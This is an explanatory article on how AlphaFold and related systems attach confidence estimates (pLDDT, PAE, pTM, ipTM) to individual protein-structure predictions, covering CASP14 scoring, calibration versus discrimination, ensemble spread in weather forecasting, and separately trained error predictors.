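# Confidence estimates and error flags for individual AI predictions, from AlphaFold 2 to medicine and language models

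## What did AlphaFold 2's score of "above 90 for two-thirds of proteins" leave out?

A confidence estimate is a number that a prediction system attaches to an output to predict how accurate that output is. An error flag is a mark on a single output that warns the user to check it, distrust it or leave it unused. Designers usually set the flag to appear when the confidence estimate falls below a cutoff. Both exist because average accuracy describes a batch of outputs, while the user normally has just one.

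In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from the London company DeepMind, predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier method. People usually summarized the result as a score above 90 out of 100 for about two-thirds of the test proteins. Critics soon asked how a biologist could tell whether a given protein belonged to the other third. The summary also left out how far those proteins fell short and whether the shortfall would matter.

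### Proteins, CASP and GDT_TS

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters measure that shape by X-ray crystallography (using crystals of the protein), cryo-electron microscopy (using frozen molecules) or nuclear magnetic resonance, NMR (using proteins in solution). Measuring a single structure can take years. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), reported about 170,000 measured structures and 180 million known protein sequences, so a way to compute the shape from the sequence alone was appealing.

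CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind test of computed protein structures. Every two years its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet published. They send out the sequences, and teams typically have three weeks to submit up to five predicted structures for each. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. The overview of the 2020 round (CASP14), *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports 97 research groups and more than 67,000 predictions. For scoring, the organisers divided the proteins into 96 units, many of them single domains (stretches of chain that each fold into a separate compact piece), so "two-thirds of proteins" means two-thirds of these units.

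The main score is the global distance test, GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can and looks at one backbone atom per residue, the alpha carbon. It then counts how many of these atoms lie close to their measured positions. Distances are in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre; an atom is one or a few ångströms across. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

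GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of the measured position, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. Take a protein of 100 residues. If a prediction puts 70 of them within 1 Å, 88 within 2 Å, 96 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å, its GDT_TS is (70 + 88 + 96 + 98) / 4 = 88.

A different prediction for the same protein could have 88 residues within 1 Å and the remaining 12 more than 8 Å away. All four percentages would be 88, so the score would also be 88. The first model is slightly off nearly everywhere, while the second is almost perfect except for one badly misplaced segment. A chemist who cares about that segment can use the first model but not the second, and GDT_TS does not show this difference.

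The interpretation of these scores is partly a matter of convention. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built one of the first neural networks to predict structure from sequence in a single trainable system, gave a rough scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right gross arrangement of the chain about 50, and those with an accurate arrangement about 70. Scores pass 90 only when the small details are right too. Kryshtafovych and colleagues equate a score of 90 with an average error of about 1.5 Å and 80 with about 2.5 Å. They consider a prediction that scores 90 competitive with experiment because measured structures also contain errors. In earlier rounds, scores for even the easiest targets had levelled off at around 90.

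### The 2020 result in full

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the AlphaFold team's own account of the contest, reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Of 92 domains, 58 scored above 90 and 87 scored above 70, counting the best of the five structures submitted for each. The other 34 domains scored 90 or below, including 5 that scored 70 or below.

| GDT_TS (best of five) | Domains | Share of 92 |
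|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 58 | 63% |
| Above 70, up to 90 | 29 | 32% |
| 70 or below | 5 | 5% |

"Two-thirds" rounds 63% up a little. Counting the best of five predictions is also generous, since someone without the measured structure can't tell which is best. But this made little difference, as the mean score was 88.8 for the best of the five and 88.0 for the one the team had ranked first.

AlQuraishi heard the median score before the full results and worried that it hid a tail of poor predictions. The full distribution showed that five of 93 structures scored below 70 (sources differ slightly in how many units they count). AlQuraishi had expected a median of about 80, and had not expected most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 on some proteins for which the next best method scored about 20, a score that indicates a nonsense prediction. AlQuraishi considered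 the problem solved for single protein chains, with exceptions that included complexes of several chains and proteins that depend on metals or other partners for their shape.

None of these percentages is a success rate for proteins in general. CASP's organisers look for difficult targets, and according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a recently solved structure picked at random would on average be easier than most of them. That alone would make 63% too low, but other features of the test make it too high. CASP can score only the parts of a protein that an experiment has resolved, so floppy stretches with no fixed shape aren't counted. The figures also cover only single chains and domains, whereas most proteins work in contact with other molecules. How well AlphaFold 2 predicts a particular protein depends on what sort of protein it is.

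### Whether a score below 90 is good enough

The two-thirds figure reached the public through CASP's press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (30 November 2020). In the next sentence, which got less attention, the organisers wrote that "AlphaFold's accuracy with most of the other proteins was also high", though not quite at the same level. The breakdown supports this, since 29 of the 34 domains that did not pass 90 passed 70.

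Whether those 29 count as failures depends on how the predictions are used, and drug design is about the most demanding use. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, argued on the blog site Occam's Typewriter (2020) that reliable work on drugs or protein chemistry needs atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å. AlphaFold 2's best prediction had an error of 0.9 Å over all atoms, so by that standard none of its predictions were good enough, including the two-thirds that scored above 90. AlQuraishi agreed that the effects would reach drug discovery late, but argued that a great many questions in biology need accuracy of only 3 or 4 Å, and that AlphaFold 2 would achieve this for ordinary single chains more than 90% of the time.

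Crystallography provided a practical test of the models within the contest. An X-ray experiment records the strength of the scattered rays but not their phases, which are needed to work out the structure. Crystallographers often start from an approximate model of the protein and use it to estimate the phases. *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, the assessors' slides (Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, 2020), lists three crystal structures that experimenters solved with the help of AlphaFold 2's models. For three further targets, the models needed trimming first. Crystallographers who have to trim a model care less about its overall score than about which parts to cut away.

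### When the measured structure is the problem

GDT_TS compares a predicted structure with a measured one, which is assumed to be correct. That assumption needs checking for AlphaFold 2's worst results. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* (Fowler and Williamson, 2022) points out that the five predictions below 70 were three chains taken from complexes and two proteins measured by NMR. The low scores for the chains from complexes are easy to explain. One chain belongs to a bacterial flagellum, in which part of each copy of the protein slots into its neighbour. The contestants did not know how the copies fitted together, and AlphaFold 2 modelled a single copy on its own.

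The NMR case, CASP target T1029, is a 125-residue protein from a cyanobacterium. AlphaFold 2's five models scored 46 to 47 against the measured structure, with the backbone about 7 Å out, and no other group scored above 50. NMR yields a list of signal peaks, many of which mark pairs of hydrogen atoms that lie close together, and the analyst looks for a structure that accounts for them. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested every model directly against those peaks. On its measure of fit, an accurate structure generally scores above 0.60. The published NMR structure scored 0.19 to 0.27, and more than half of all the CASP14 predictions for T1029 fitted the data better.

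The original analysts had concentrated on peaks they could assign to atoms without ambiguity, and had left out many others in the spectra. Huang and colleagues picked the peaks again, used AlphaFold 2's models as a starting point for assigning them to atoms, and calculated a new structure. Its fit rose to between 0.66 and 0.69. AlphaFold 2's models scored 89 to 90 against this revised structure.

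A structure that AlphaFold 2 helped to produce will tend to agree with AlphaFold 2, but two facts make this circularity less serious. First, the revised structure differs from AlphaFold 2's models and fits the peaks slightly better than they do, so the data also influenced the result. Second, Fowler and Williamson found the original structure to be poor using a separate method, which measures the rigidity of each part of the chain with a different kind of NMR measurement and compares it with the rigidity that a proposed structure implies. On that test, 51% of the CASP14 predictions for T1029 scored better than the best model in the original NMR set.

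The other NMR protein, T1027, is a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal. AlphaFold 2 scored 66 to 67 on it, and here the measured structure fits the NMR data clearly better than any prediction. The protein is unusually mobile, and AlphaFold 2 packed the wrong helix into its core. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that a small fraction of the molecules may take up the predicted form.

Smaller doubts of the same kind apply to some of the 29 domains in the middle band. In a crystal, neighbouring molecules press on one another and can bend loops out of their natural position. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that one CASP assessor examined seven targets, with scores from 72 to 93, where the best models differed from experiment in small regions. Of the 105 residues involved, 64 lay close to contacts between molecules. The harder targets also tended to have poorer experimental data, they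 add, so it is difficult to say how much of the drop in score on those targets is due to AlphaFold 2. The same problem affects any attempt to grade confidence estimates. High confidence in a model of T1029 would have looked badly misplaced when checked against the original structure, but justified when checked against the revised one.

### Which two-thirds?

Curry's post contained a second objection, which applies however the predictions are used. Curry wrote that two-thirds was impressive, but that DeepMind did not know which two-thirds of its predictions were closest to correct until somebody compared them with the experiments. "Would you buy a satnav that was only 67% accurate?" Curry asked. One commenter replied that such a satnav beats waiting a year for the map. That may be so, but Curry was objecting to the lack of warnings, and a driver who is warned about the doubtful turnings is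 much better off than one who isn't.

On 12 December, about ten days later, Curry withdrew the satnav line. The statement was strictly true, the correction said, but it missed the more important point that each prediction's GDT_TS broadly correlates with the closeness of its match to the experimental structure. This is a weak reason for withdrawing. GDT_TS correlates with closeness to the measured structure because it is a measure of that closeness, and nobody can calculate it until the measured structure exists. A biologist with a new protein has no GDT_TS to consult. (A kinder reading is that Curry had come to see the predictions as better and worse by degrees, and no longer as simply right or wrong. That is fair, and it still does not tell anyone which are the worse ones.)

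A much better reply was that the claim was factually wrong. AlphaFold 2 produced a confidence estimate for every residue of every structure at the time of prediction. The team's entry in CASP's book of conference abstracts lists, among the system's outputs, an estimate of each residue's lDDT, a score for how well the distances around that residue match the measured structure. The team used these estimates to rank its submissions. DeepMind's announcement also said that AlphaFold could predict which parts of a structure were reliable "using an internal confidence measure", but the sentence is easy to miss because it appears well below the 92.4, in a paragraph about the system's design. The idea was not unique to DeepMind, since CASP14 required the groups to submit error estimates in ångströms with their models, according to *Predicting residue‐specific qualities of individual protein models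 using residual neural networks*.

The team acted on the score during the contest. One target was an RNA polymerase 2,180 residues long, which CASP had also released as nine separate pieces. AlphaFold 2's first attempts at the pieces had average confidence scores from 37.5 to 83.9. Because some of these scores were low and the five models disagreed, the team tried again with more information from the full chain. The three pieces with the lowest confidence (37.5, 54.7 and 73.1) were the three worst of the first attempts, with GDT_TS values of 16.6, 44.0 and 55.0 respectively. The versions the team finally submitted scored 83.3, 87.7 and 71.7. The confidence scores didn't flag every weak prediction, since another piece with a confidence of 79.7 had scored only 62.1 at the first attempt. But they gave the team some idea of where its predictions were weak before any comparison with experiment.

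Something similar happened with ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. AlphaFold 2 found only 19 related sequences and reported low confidence. The researchers added five more sequences, ran variants of the system and chose among the results mainly by confidence score. The resulting model had a GDT_TS of 87.

In December 2020, outsiders had no evidence that the score worked in general. AlQuraishi knew of the ORF8 episode and thought that AlphaFold 2 might be able to warn users about its few bad predictions, "but we don't know that for sure yet". He was right to be cautious, because a handful of cases in which DeepMind's own staff had used the score well could not show how well it would serve a stranger with an arbitrary protein. In July 2021 DeepMind (2021) presented the score publicly as pLDDT, short for predicted lDDT, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*,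 the main paper on the system, tested it on a large set of newer structures and found it reliable.

### Calibration and discrimination

Curry's 67% also helps show what a confidence estimate has to do. Two properties matter, and a system can have either without the other.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed results. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence turn out right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks good outputs above bad ones, whatever its numerical values. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions, 67 good and 33 bad, and gives each one a confidence of 67%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the bad predictions because any cutoff flags either all 100 or none.

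A second system gives 90% to each of the 67 good predictions and 80% to each of the 33 bad ones. These numbers are poor as probabilities, because all of the predictions given 90% are right and all of those given 80% are wrong. Yet flagging everything below 85% picks out exactly the 33 bad predictions. Finding that cutoff requires past cases with known answers.

Real systems look more like a third one, which gives 60 predictions a confidence of 95% and the other 40 a confidence of 25%. Of the 60, 57 are good (95%), and of the 40, 10 are good (25%), so it is calibrated in both groups. It also separates good predictions from bad ones fairly well.

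| Confidence given | Calibrated? | Cutoff for a flag | Bad predictions flagged, of 33 | Good predictions flagged, of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% to all 100 | Yes | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% to the good, 80% to the bad | No | 85% | 33 | 0 |
| 95% to 60, 25% to 40 | Yes | 50% | 30 | 10 |

The third system lets three bad predictions through and sends ten good ones for needless checking. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much effort a check takes, which calibration and discrimination don't measure.

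Someone who knows only that AlphaFold 2 scores above 90 for two-thirds of proteins is in the position described in the table's first row. The figure is accurate for the batch but gives every protein in it the same odds. The pLDDT score varies between proteins and between residues, so it can in principle separate good predictions from bad ones. It does not belong in the table, though, because its scale of 0 to 100 does not measure probability. A pLDDT of 80 is a forecast that the residue's lDDT will be about 80, not an 80% chance that the residue is correct.

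## How can a model estimate its own error on one case?

AlphaFold 2 learned from examples to estimate its errors, just as it learned to predict structures. About a quarter of the examples in its final round of training came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. (The rest were structures that an earlier version of the network had predicted.) For the examples from the archive, the training program could compare AlphaFold 2's prediction with the measured structure, and a small part of the network learned to predict the result of that comparison for each residue. That part makes the same prediction for a user's new protein, which has no measured structure to compare with, and this prediction is pLDDT.

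### What pLDDT predicts

The target of the prediction is lDDT, short for local distance difference test. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* describes the calculation for a single residue. Start from its alpha carbon in the measured structure and find all the other alpha carbons within 15 Å. Measure the distance to each of these neighbours, then measure the same distances in the predicted structure. Work out what share of the distances agree to within 0.5 Å, and repeat for 1, 2 and 4 Å. The residue's lDDT is the average of the four shares, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

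lDDT = 100 × (S0.5 + S1 + S2 + S4) / 4

If a residue has 20 neighbours and the prediction preserves 12 of the distances to within 0.5 Å, 15 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å, the shares are 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00, and the lDDT is 81.25.

The formula for lDDT looks like the one for GDT_TS, but lDDT uses only distances within each structure. These stay the same however the structure is turned, so there is no need to lay one structure over the other. A badly placed segment at one end of a chain therefore does not lower the scores of residues at the other end.

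### From bins to a single number

When a training protein has a measured structure, the training program can calculate the true lDDT of every residue in AlphaFold 2's prediction. The program sorts each value into one of 50 bins, each two points wide. A small network takes the residue's final activations (the numbers the main network has computed for it by the end of the prediction) and outputs a probability for each bin.

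The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small network gave to the correct bin. A probability of 0.45 gives a penalty of about 0.8, while 0.05 gives about 3.0. If there are many residues that the network can't distinguish between, and 45% of them fall in a certain bin, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives that bin a probability of 45%. Training therefore pushes the network towards probabilities that match how often residues fall in each bin, at least for proteins like those in its training data.

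To get pLDDT, AlphaFold multiplies the centre of each bin by its probability and adds up the results. The example below uses two invented residues, with bins ten points wide to keep the sums short. It omits bins that have zero probability for both residues.

| lDDT bin | Centre | Probability, residue A | Probability, residue B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | 35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40–50 | 45 | 0.05 | 0 |
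| 60–70 | 65 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 70–80 | 75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80–90 | 85 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 90–100 | 95 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The sum is 2.25 + 6.5 + 18.75 + 38.25 + 14.25 = 80 for residue A and 8.75 + 71.25 = 80 for residue B. But the chance that the lDDT exceeds 90 is 15% for A and 75% for B, and the chance that it exceeds 70 is 85% for A and 75% for B. pLDDT is an expected accuracy, so a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the residue is correct. That chance depends on what counts as correct and on how the possible lDDT values are distributed around the average.

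A network can sometimes detect an error that it can't correct, because detection is often easier. AlphaFold 2 relies on comparing a protein with related sequences, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 of them. A network can learn that having few related sequences tends to go with poor structures, even if it can't produce the right structure. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) similarly argues that in AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, the part that estimates error can become sensitive to errors that the structure generator keeps making, because the two parts have different training goals. But some errors may leave no trace in the activations, and a prediction with such an error will get a high confidence score.

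### The four display bands

AlphaFold's public database colours each residue by its pLDDT. The training page *pLDDT*, from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the database, explains the bands roughly as follows.

| pLDDT | Label | Colour | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Dark blue | Backbone and side chains both accurate |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | Light blue | Backbone correct, some side chains misplaced |
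| 50 to 70 | Low | Yellow | Backbone may be wrong |
| Below 50 | Very low | Orange | No fixed structure, or too little information to predict one |

The lowest band includes both stretches of protein that are naturally floppy, and so have no single structure to predict, and stretches that do have a structure but one AlphaFold 2 lacks the information to find. DeepMind advises users not to interpret regions scoring below 50, except as a possible sign of disorder.

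High confidence scores can also mislead. The protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed shape on its own and folds into a helix only when it binds its partner, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts the helix with high confidence for the protein alone. EMBL-EBI notes that the bound structure was in the training set. The prediction matches that structure well but misrepresents the free protein.

### Two good domains in the wrong places

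Many proteins consist of two or more compact domains joined by a flexible linker. A predicted structure could have both domains perfect but one rotated 60 degrees about a hinge in the linker. If the centre of that domain lies 40 Å from the hinge, it is also 40 Å from where it should be, a huge error by the standards of structural biology.

lDDT hardly registers it. Nearly all the neighbours within 15 Å of a residue belong to the same domain, and the distances inside a domain do not change when the whole domain moves. Only residues close to the boundary between the domains lose points. The true lDDT is close to 100 almost everywhere, so even a flawless pLDDT would be close to 100 as well. No improvement in pLDDT could fix this, because the error lies outside what lDDT measures.

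AlphaFold therefore has a further output for pairs of residues, the predicted aligned error (PAE). For residues i and j, the program aligns the predicted and measured structures on three backbone atoms of residue i during training, then measures how far the predicted alpha carbon of residue j is from its measured position. The network learns to assign a probability to each of 64 error bins, which are 0.5 Å wide, with everything beyond about 32 Å in the last bin. PAE is the expected error, calculated the same way as pLDDT. If a pair has a 70% chance of an error around 0.75 Å and a 30% chance of one around 1.25 Å, its PAE is 0.9 Å.

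For the protein with the swung domain, a good PAE would be small for pairs within either domain and large for pairs that span the two. Software usually draws the values as a square plot with the residues along both sides, so confidently predicted domains show up as blocks on the diagonal. *AlphaFold Error Estimates* (Goddard, 2022) uses the plot to divide the mouse insulin receptor chain into its domains.

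PAE also depends on direction, so aligning on residue i and measuring the error at residue j can give a different value from aligning on j and measuring the error at i. If the predicted orientation of residue i is uncertain by 10 degrees, the position of a residue 30 Å away may be off by about 5 Å when aligned on i, while the error in the reverse direction may be small.

### pTM and ipTM

A table of errors for every pair is a lot to read, so AlphaFold condenses it into pTM, a prediction of the TM-score. The TM-score (template modelling score) measures the match between two whole structures on a scale from 0 to 1. After the best superposition, a residue that is d ångströms out of place contributes

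1 / (1 + (d/d0)²)

and the score is the average over all residues. A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1, and one that is out by d0 contributes a half. The scale d0 grows with the length L of the protein, as d0 = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8, and comes to about 8 Å for 500 residues.

AlphaFold can't find the best superposition without the measured structure, so it uses a substitute, which Dunbrack (2025) explains in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*. AlphaFold aligns on each residue i in turn, calculates the expected contribution of every residue j from the error bins for that pair, and averages over j. The highest of these averages is pTM. The AlphaFold team added this output through further training after the CASP14 contest.

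For complexes, the part that matters most is usually how the chains fit together. Evans, O’Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, introduced a version of the score, interface pTM or ipTM, that only counts pairs of residues in different chains:

ipTM = max over i of { (1/|D|) × Σ (j in D) E[ 1 / (1 + (e_ij/d0)²) ] }

Here D is the set of all residues outside the chain that contains i, |D| is their number, e_ij is the error of j when the structures are aligned on i, and E is the expected value over the 64 bins. Evans and colleagues ranked their models by 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM. (Mixtures like this are a design choice. Boltz-1, a later system, uses 0.8 × pLDDT + 0.2 × pTM, according to *CONFIDE* (2025).)

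AlphaFold applies the formula to each error bin and then averages the results, which can give a different value from applying the formula to the average error, the PAE. Suppose a pair has a 50% chance of an error of 5.25 Å and a 50% chance of 24.75 Å, and d0 is 8 Å. AlphaFold's method gives 0.40. The PAE is 15 Å, and putting that into the formula gives 0.22. Dunbrack nevertheless found that values calculated from the PAE correlate closely with AlphaFold's own.

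Evans and colleagues show one complex (database code 6QF7) whose predicted coordinates are wrong. The error plot indicates the problem, with low predicted error within each chain and large blocks of high predicted error between chains. But ipTM can also be low when the contact between two proteins is predicted correctly. Dunbrack modelled the signalling protein KRAS with the part of the protein RAF1 that binds to it, and got an ipTM of 0.9. Adding 120 disordered residues to both chains lowered the ipTM to 0.59.

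The drop follows from the formula. The best residue to align on is in the contact between the two proteins. With that alignment, 59% of the residues in KRAS contribute about 0.9 each, and the other 41%, the added disordered ones, contribute about 0.2 each. The average is 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.61, very close to the reported value. Adding disorder to only one chain had no effect, because AlphaFold could still align on a residue in that chain and average over the fully ordered partner. Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE, leaves out pairs with a high PAE and reduces d0 according to the number of residues that remain. It gives 0.8 for the complex with the added disorder.

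Evans and colleagues define d0 by the number of residues in D, but Dunbrack reports that the software uses the length of the entire complex, so errors lower the score less. Dunbrack (2026), in *Rēs ipSAE adhūc loquuntur*, reports that AlphaFold 3 gives only the larger of the two directional values for a pair of chains, whereas Boltz-2 gives both. A misleading ipTM may come from bad error estimates rather than the formula, so *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* recalculates the scores from perfect PAE values. Like pLDDT, ipTM is not a probability. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, describe it as an estimate of structural similarity and convert it into a probability by fitting it to cases with known answers.

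### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions as well as proteins. It uses diffusion, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness over many steps. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain why the old way of training the confidence outputs does not work with diffusion.

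During training, AlphaFold 2 predicted a complete structure for every example, so the error of a finished prediction could always be measured. In diffusion training, noise is added to the atom positions of a measured structure and the network learns to remove it in one step, which doesn't produce a finished prediction. The error of that step is a poor substitute because the network started from a noisy copy of the correct structure, which it won't have when a user submits a new protein.

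To solve this, the team had AlphaFold 3 also run the whole diffusion process during training, from noise to a complete structure, with larger steps than usual. They call this a mini-rollout. The program matches identical chains and molecules with their measured counterparts, calculates the real errors, and uses them to train the confidence part of the network. This part is therefore trained on somewhat coarser structures than the ones it will later score. The evaluation in the same paper suggests that this does little harm, since the confidence scores still tracked accuracy on newly released structures.

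AlphaFold 3 also gives each atom its own pLDDT, which is trained to predict a modified lDDT. It keeps PAE and adds a matrix, PDE, that predicts the error in each pairwise distance without an alignment. In the four-chain complex 7T82, PAE was low for the two pairs of chains that AlphaFold 3 had placed well and highest for two pairs whose contacts were entirely wrong.

Diffusion also made the confidence scores more necessary. AlphaFold 2 tended to draw disordered regions as long, loose ribbons that an experienced user could recognize at a glance. A diffusion model produces sharp local detail even where the prediction is uncertain, and may fill a disordered region with a plausible compact structure. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold-Multimer predictions, which contain the same ribbons, to the training data. Some invented structure remains, typically with very low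 confidence, but a user who hides the confidence colours may see nothing wrong with it.

### Running many predictions

Once AlphaFold has predicted a structure, it can produce confidence scores with almost no extra computation. For systems without such outputs, the most established method is to make many varied predictions and measure how much they disagree. Weather services have done this for decades. They call the set of forecasts an ensemble and its standard deviation the spread.

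Suppose five forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20 °C. The mean is 17 °C and the spread is 2.2 °C. On another day the forecasts are 8, 13, 17, 21 and 26 °C. The mean is again 17 °C but the spread is 7.0 °C, so a gardener worried about frost should treat the two sets of forecasts differently.

The spread is only useful if it matches the real errors, and a single day can't show whether it does. Forecasters collect many days and compare the spread with the typical (root-mean-square) error of the ensemble mean. If the real weather behaves like one more member of an ensemble of M forecasts, then

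typical error = spread × √(1 + 1/M)

The extra term accounts for the small error that comes from averaging only a few forecasts. With five forecasts and a spread of 2.2 °C, the typical error should be about 2.4 °C. With 50 forecasts, the correction is only 1%. If the typical error on days with that spread were 3.5 °C, the spread would be far too small and the ensemble overconfident.

AI forecasting systems don't automatically produce the right amount of spread. In Google DeepMind's tests of its diffusion-based system GenCast, published in Nature in December 2024, the spread was generally close to the error. The company also built an ensemble from GraphCast, an older system trained to give a single best forecast, by slightly altering the starting conditions each time. Those forecasts agreed with one another too much for most variables. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts,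 whose AI ensemble of about 50 forecasts went into operation in July 2025, addresses this problem by training with a score that rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome and penalizes them for being too close together.

Comparing repeated predictions can also show which parts of a protein model to trust. Dunbrack made 25 models of RAF1 bound to a related protein, KSR1. The two kinase domains (the parts that carry or resemble the enzyme) had much the same arrangement across the models, while the positions of the other domains varied. A user could reasonably take the arrangement of the kinase domains seriously and ignore where the models put the other domains.

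Agreement can also mislead, because all the predictions come from the same training. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drug molecules. Abramson and colleagues show ten AlphaFold 3 predictions of the unbound protein, and all ten are closed. Their agreement would have suggested that the answer was right. Abramson and colleagues also warn that different random starts do not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

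The other drawback is computing time. On the graphics processor that the AlphaFold team used for its timings, one AlphaFold 2 model took 1.1 minutes for a protein of 384 residues and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500. Twenty-five runs of the smaller protein would take about half an hour, and a thousand would take 18 hours. AlphaFold 3 does benefit from a thousand starts when it models antibodies bound to their targets, but there the gain comes from using ipTM to choose among more structures. Weather forecasters get more from repeated runs, since each forecast in the ensemble is also a possible future that they can plan for. A user can apply the same idea to a language model by asking a question several times and comparing the answers.

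### Distance from the training data

Users can also judge reliability from the input alone. If a new case resembles nothing in the training data, there is reason to trust the output less. This takes less computation than other approaches because it requires one search and no extra predictions, but the user needs access to the training data and a sensible measure of resemblance.

To measure how closely AlphaFold-Multimer's test complexes resembled its training set, Evans and colleagues multiplied the share of identical residues by the share of the chain that the match covered. A match with 50% identity over 80% of a chain would score 0.40. They scored each pair by its worse-matched chain and searched the training set for the best match to both chains together. Across their test set of recent complexes, they found fairly little correlation between this similarity and the quality of the prediction.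 AlphaFold-Multimer evidently does more than copy known structures, but distance from the training set, measured this way, is a poor warning signal.

The number of related sequences is a better guide to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Accuracy drops steeply below about 30 sequences, as described above, and improves only slightly beyond about 100. A low count is therefore a good reason to doubt a prediction, but the count can't distinguish between proteins that all have many related sequences. It also misses other causes of failure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports much weaker results for proteins whose shape depends mostly on contacts with different chains, however many related sequences they have. The 4E-BP2 example shows that a close match in the training data can itself cause an error.

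Distance from the training data also isn't measured in units of error, so someone has to check past cases to find out how much less accurate predictions usually are at a similarity of 0.40. Distance is probably most useful as a check on the other methods, because a trained confidence score is least reliable on inputs unlike those it learned from.

### Training a second model

The remaining option is to train a separate model to predict the first model's errors. Protein researchers did this before AlphaFold 2. *QMEANDisCo* predicts the lDDT of each residue in a finished structure from any program. Researchers can use such a model to compare the outputs of different programs. However, its input doesn't include the activations of the program that made the prediction, so it may miss signs of error that AlphaFold's own confidence network can use.

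Newer systems often fall in between. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a protein model from Apple that generates structures by a process closely related to diffusion. They trained the structure model first and froze it. Then they had it generate complete structures and trained a separate four-layer network to predict the lDDT of each residue from the frozen model's internal representation, with 50 bins as in AlphaFold 2. Because the structure model is frozen, training the second network can't change it, and the second network's target doesn't shift during training. This approach adds a training stage, and the structure model has to generate full structures throughout it.

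*Orb-v3* (2025) applies the AlphaFold idea to predicting the forces on atoms in simulations of molecules and materials. Its confidence network trains alongside the main model, on the main model's current errors. Those errors shrink as training goes on, so the confidence network's target keeps changing. To steady its training, the developers used only predictions with fairly small errors, closer to those of the finished model. They also blocked its training signal from reaching the main network. The resulting scores correlated well with the actual force errors, even on kinds of data that the model had not trained on.

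An error predictor, whether built into the first model or separate from it, needs many cases with known answers, ideally ones the first model did not train on. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has already seen, so an error predictor trained on those examples will underestimate the error on new ones. The predictor also has to be retrained, or at least rechecked, whenever the first model changes, because the new version may make errors on different cases.

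## When AlphaFold is confident, how often is it right?

A fair test of pLDDT needs structures the network did not see in training. DeepMind ran such a test in 2021 and reported the results in two papers. Other groups have since compared confident predictions with experimental data and looked for cases where confident predictions are wrong.

### The developers' tests

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* compared pLDDT with the true lDDT of 10,795 protein chains, all newer than anything in the training data. The correlation was 0.76 (a value of 1 would put every point on a straight line), and the best-fitting line was

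lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 had an expected lDDT of 88.6, and a chain with a pLDDT of 60 had an expected lDDT of 58.7. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared the two scores for 2,756,569 single residues from 10,215 chains. The correlation was 0.73, and the fitted line was lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9, which gives 88.9 at a pLDDT of 90 and about 50 at a pLDDT of 50. In both comparisons, pLDDT was on average very close to the actual lDDT.

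Both papers used recent entries in the Protein Data Bank, so they are closer to one test than to two independent ones. The test was also fairly easy. Most of the 10,795 chains probably had a close match in AlphaFold 2's training data, since only 3,144 remained when the first paper excluded such chains for another analysis. And, as in CASP, predictions could be checked only for residues that an experiment had resolved.

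pLDDT can match true lDDT on average and still be far off for individual residues. If nine out of ten residues with a pLDDT of 90 have a true lDDT of 95 and the tenth has 45, their average true lDDT is 90.

With a correlation of 0.73, predicting each residue's lDDT from its pLDDT and the fitted line gives a typical (root-mean-square) error about a third smaller than guessing the overall average lDDT for every residue (√(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68). The typical error may have been modest to begin with, since AlphaFold 2 predicts most proteins of this kind well, but a single score of 90 still can't rule out a large error.

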